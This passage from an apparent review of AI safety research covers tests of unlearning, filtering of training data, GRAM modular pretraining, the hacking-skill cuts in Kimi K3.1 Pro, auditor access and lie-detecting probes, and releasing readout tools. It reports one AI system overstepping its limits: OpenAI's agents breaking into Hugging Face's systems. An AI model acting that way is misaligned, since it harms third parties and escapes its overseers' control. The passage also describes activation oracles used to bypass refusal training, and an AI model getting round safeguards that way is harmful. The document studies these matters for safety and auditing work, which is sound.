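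The score ranked models trained without a set of facts above models trained with them 97% of the time, the best result among 20 measures. A version of the logit lens did so 93% of the time. Models trained without half of the facts scored between 0.46 and 0.50, as they should. However, the facts concerned invented authors and were learned in a short round of training, so they may be easier to separate from the rest of a model than facts repeated many times in pretraining. A developer would also have to train a second large model without the material, which an outside auditor could rarely do.

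Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether a model knows a subject that doesn't require a second model for comparison (*The Geometry of Ignorance*). They ask a question about a subject such as Harry Potter, ask it again with the identifying details removed, and subtract one activation from the other. If the model knows the subject, the differences from many such questions should point in similar directions. Their measures separated Harry Potter from invented authors in all ten models they tried. But the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the other questions concern several unrelated authors, and that alone could make the directions for the invented authors more scattered.

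The more scattered these directions were after unlearning, the less knowledge examples in the prompt tended to bring back (a correlation of about −0.5). For other attacks, different measures worked better, and whether the relationship was positive or negative depended on the attack. A test like this might help to choose which models to examine further, but it can't certify that knowledge is gone. A clean result from an activation oracle can't certify that either, given the blind spots reported in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*.

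### Leaving the knowledge out of training

If a model never learns something, someone who downloads its weights can't decode it or uncover it by fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering text on dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful applications) out of the training data. The filtered models performed as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. They resisted attempts to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens. Existing protections added after training typically failed within a few hundred steps.

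Enough retraining can teach a model what was filtered out of its training data, so filtering only makes that knowledge harder to restore. Filtering also doesn't prevent the model from using a document that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds on the web, and it removes the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers.

Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have worked on a way around this last problem. Anthropic points out that refusal training and filters on a model's inputs and outputs leave the model's stored knowledge unchanged. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes GRAM, a method that instead tries to confine each kind of risky knowledge to its own part of the model. For each subject, such as virology, GRAM adds a small module to every MLP layer. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights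 and the virology module to predict the next token, but training updates the module more often than the general weights. Deleting the module after training should remove most of what the model learned about virology.

They measure performance by comparison with an ordinary model trained on all the data:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{\text{training the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss}}{\text{its total training}}$$

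Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. A ratio of 0.5 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training.

In an experiment with 800-million-parameter models, the risky subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, each making up about 0.25% of the training data. Deleting a GRAM model's modules worked nearly as well as filtering those subjects out of the data, even after the researchers fine-tuned the models on the missing subjects. Models treated with MaxEnt, a conventional unlearning method, recovered almost to the level of the ordinary model after fine-tuning. Each of a GRAM model's four modules can be kept or deleted, so one model can be set up in 16 ways, while filtering would need a separate training run for each.

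The main alternative to GRAM was to train a model on filtered data and then add a small adapter for each subject. This simpler method worked about as well in most tests. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on together, and when half of the training data had no subject labels. Filtering also did worse than GRAM in the test with missing labels, because unlabelled virology text went into the general data. Missing labels are likely in practice, because nobody can label all the text used to train a large model.

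The tests covered models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The compute ratio on deleted subjects fell as the models grew, which is encouraging, but the larger models still predicted text on those subjects better than the smaller ones did. A very large model might therefore retain a dangerous amount of knowledge even with a low ratio. Roland and colleagues have not yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. The reported tests relied on predictions and fine-tuning, so trying readouts on a model with its modules deleted would be useful.

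For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the modules before publishing, because anyone who downloaded them switched off could turn them back on. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar design with a switchable store for Harry Potter. Given the opening line of the first book, the model mentioned Hogwarts when the store was on and continued with a meeting of colleges in Massachusetts when it was off. With the store off, the model also matched a retrained model on 200 fill-in questions.

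### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering is harder when an unwanted ability depends on the same material as a useful one. In October 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in its general mid-training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open-weight version and kept ordinary coding tasks.

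Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills had a modest effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts removed 9.5 points of the 57.2-point gain over Kimi K3, or about a sixth.

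Part of the reason may be that Moonshot made the cuts late. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with further training, so the cuts could not affect what K3 had already learned. The kind of skill probably matters too. Knowledge of a particular pathogen comes from a fairly small set of texts, while finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding code, which coding models are built to do. A downloader could also add security data back through fine-tuning, and the comparison doesn't show how little would be needed to close the 9.5-point gap.

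Moonshot defends the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that came out three or more months earlier. The company adds that defenders benefit from an open model too, for example when they check old code that seldom gets a security review. Constantin notes the usual objection that a developer can't recall an open model after people have downloaded it.

### Should auditors get white-box access?

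Most support for deeper access comes from academics and policy researchers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can see weights, activations and gradients can run stronger attacks, interpret a model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. They also want auditors to see documentation, code and training data. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes deeper access as increasingly important as auditors reach the limits of what they can learn by questioning a model.

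AI companies are the main opponents of giving auditors more access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that companies object because of trade secrets and privacy. Charnock and colleagues, who favour more access, accept that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of a model or even steal its weights. An auditor who works for several companies might also accidentally pass on what they learn, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by letting auditors work on site, or through an interface that returns activations while the weights stay on the company's servers.

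In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) defend black-box audits without opposing deeper ones. They argue that an auditor needs at least the ability to query the model. They add that the results of querying are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice and that the method works on any model, neither of which is true of a probe trained on activations.

Goyal and colleagues tested how much access to a model helps in detecting lies. They trained small probes for four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, varying the amount of data and the number of layers. The table shows how often the probes ranked a lie above an honest reply.

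| What the auditor had | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text and token probabilities, but no activations | – | 90% |
| The same, with activations from one layer near the output | 92% | 98% |

One layer near the output provided nearly all the benefit, and each further layer added a percentage point or less on average. This would support a compromise in which a company supplies activations from a single layer and withholds everything else. But on kinds of lies that the probes had not been trained on, the score with full access fell from 99% to 67%, and for some kinds of lies more access made the results worse.

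The comparison with text probably exaggerates what activations add. The text probe used word counts and ignored word order, so a language model reading the same transcripts would be a stronger baseline. A system prompt also told the lying models to deceive, and the probes may have partly detected that instruction. White-box access may be more useful for fine-tuning a model to test for hidden abilities than for this kind of probe, but Goyal and colleagues did not test that.

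The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without settling what level that means, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues interpret black-box access as today's best practice under the code, grey-box as the state of the art and white-box as a more innovative option. They suggest white-box access for models with a sudden jump in ability, or when the decision to deploy depends on the results.

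In practice, outside investigators get far less access than that. Goyal and colleagues describe a single outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

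### Should developers release readout tools?

There has been little public debate about releasing readouts in particular, but several developers have shown that they favour it by doing so. Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders and the natural language autoencoders from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are both public. Anthropic has also released material for testing such tools, including AuditBench, a set of 56 models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours.

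Releasing a tool lets people outside the large companies find its faults. Lek and colleagues' figures on invented details and the failures described in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* came from tests of released tools. Auditors with little time or computing power can also use a released tool instead of training their own.

The best evidence for caution comes from *Can Activation Oracles Bypass Safety Training?*, which describes sending a request through an oracle as a viable attack on a model that refuses it. The paper suggests that a systematic search for better questions could raise the success rate, but it doesn't argue that developers should withhold oracles. The added danger seems small for open models, because the oracle is useless without the weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals directly.

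An oracle or a verbalizer normally starts as a copy of the model it reads, so publishing a complete one for a closed model would mean publishing most of that model. The developer could publish only the adapter, but outsiders would have no model to attach it to. The realistic choice is whether to let auditors use the readout on the company's own machines.
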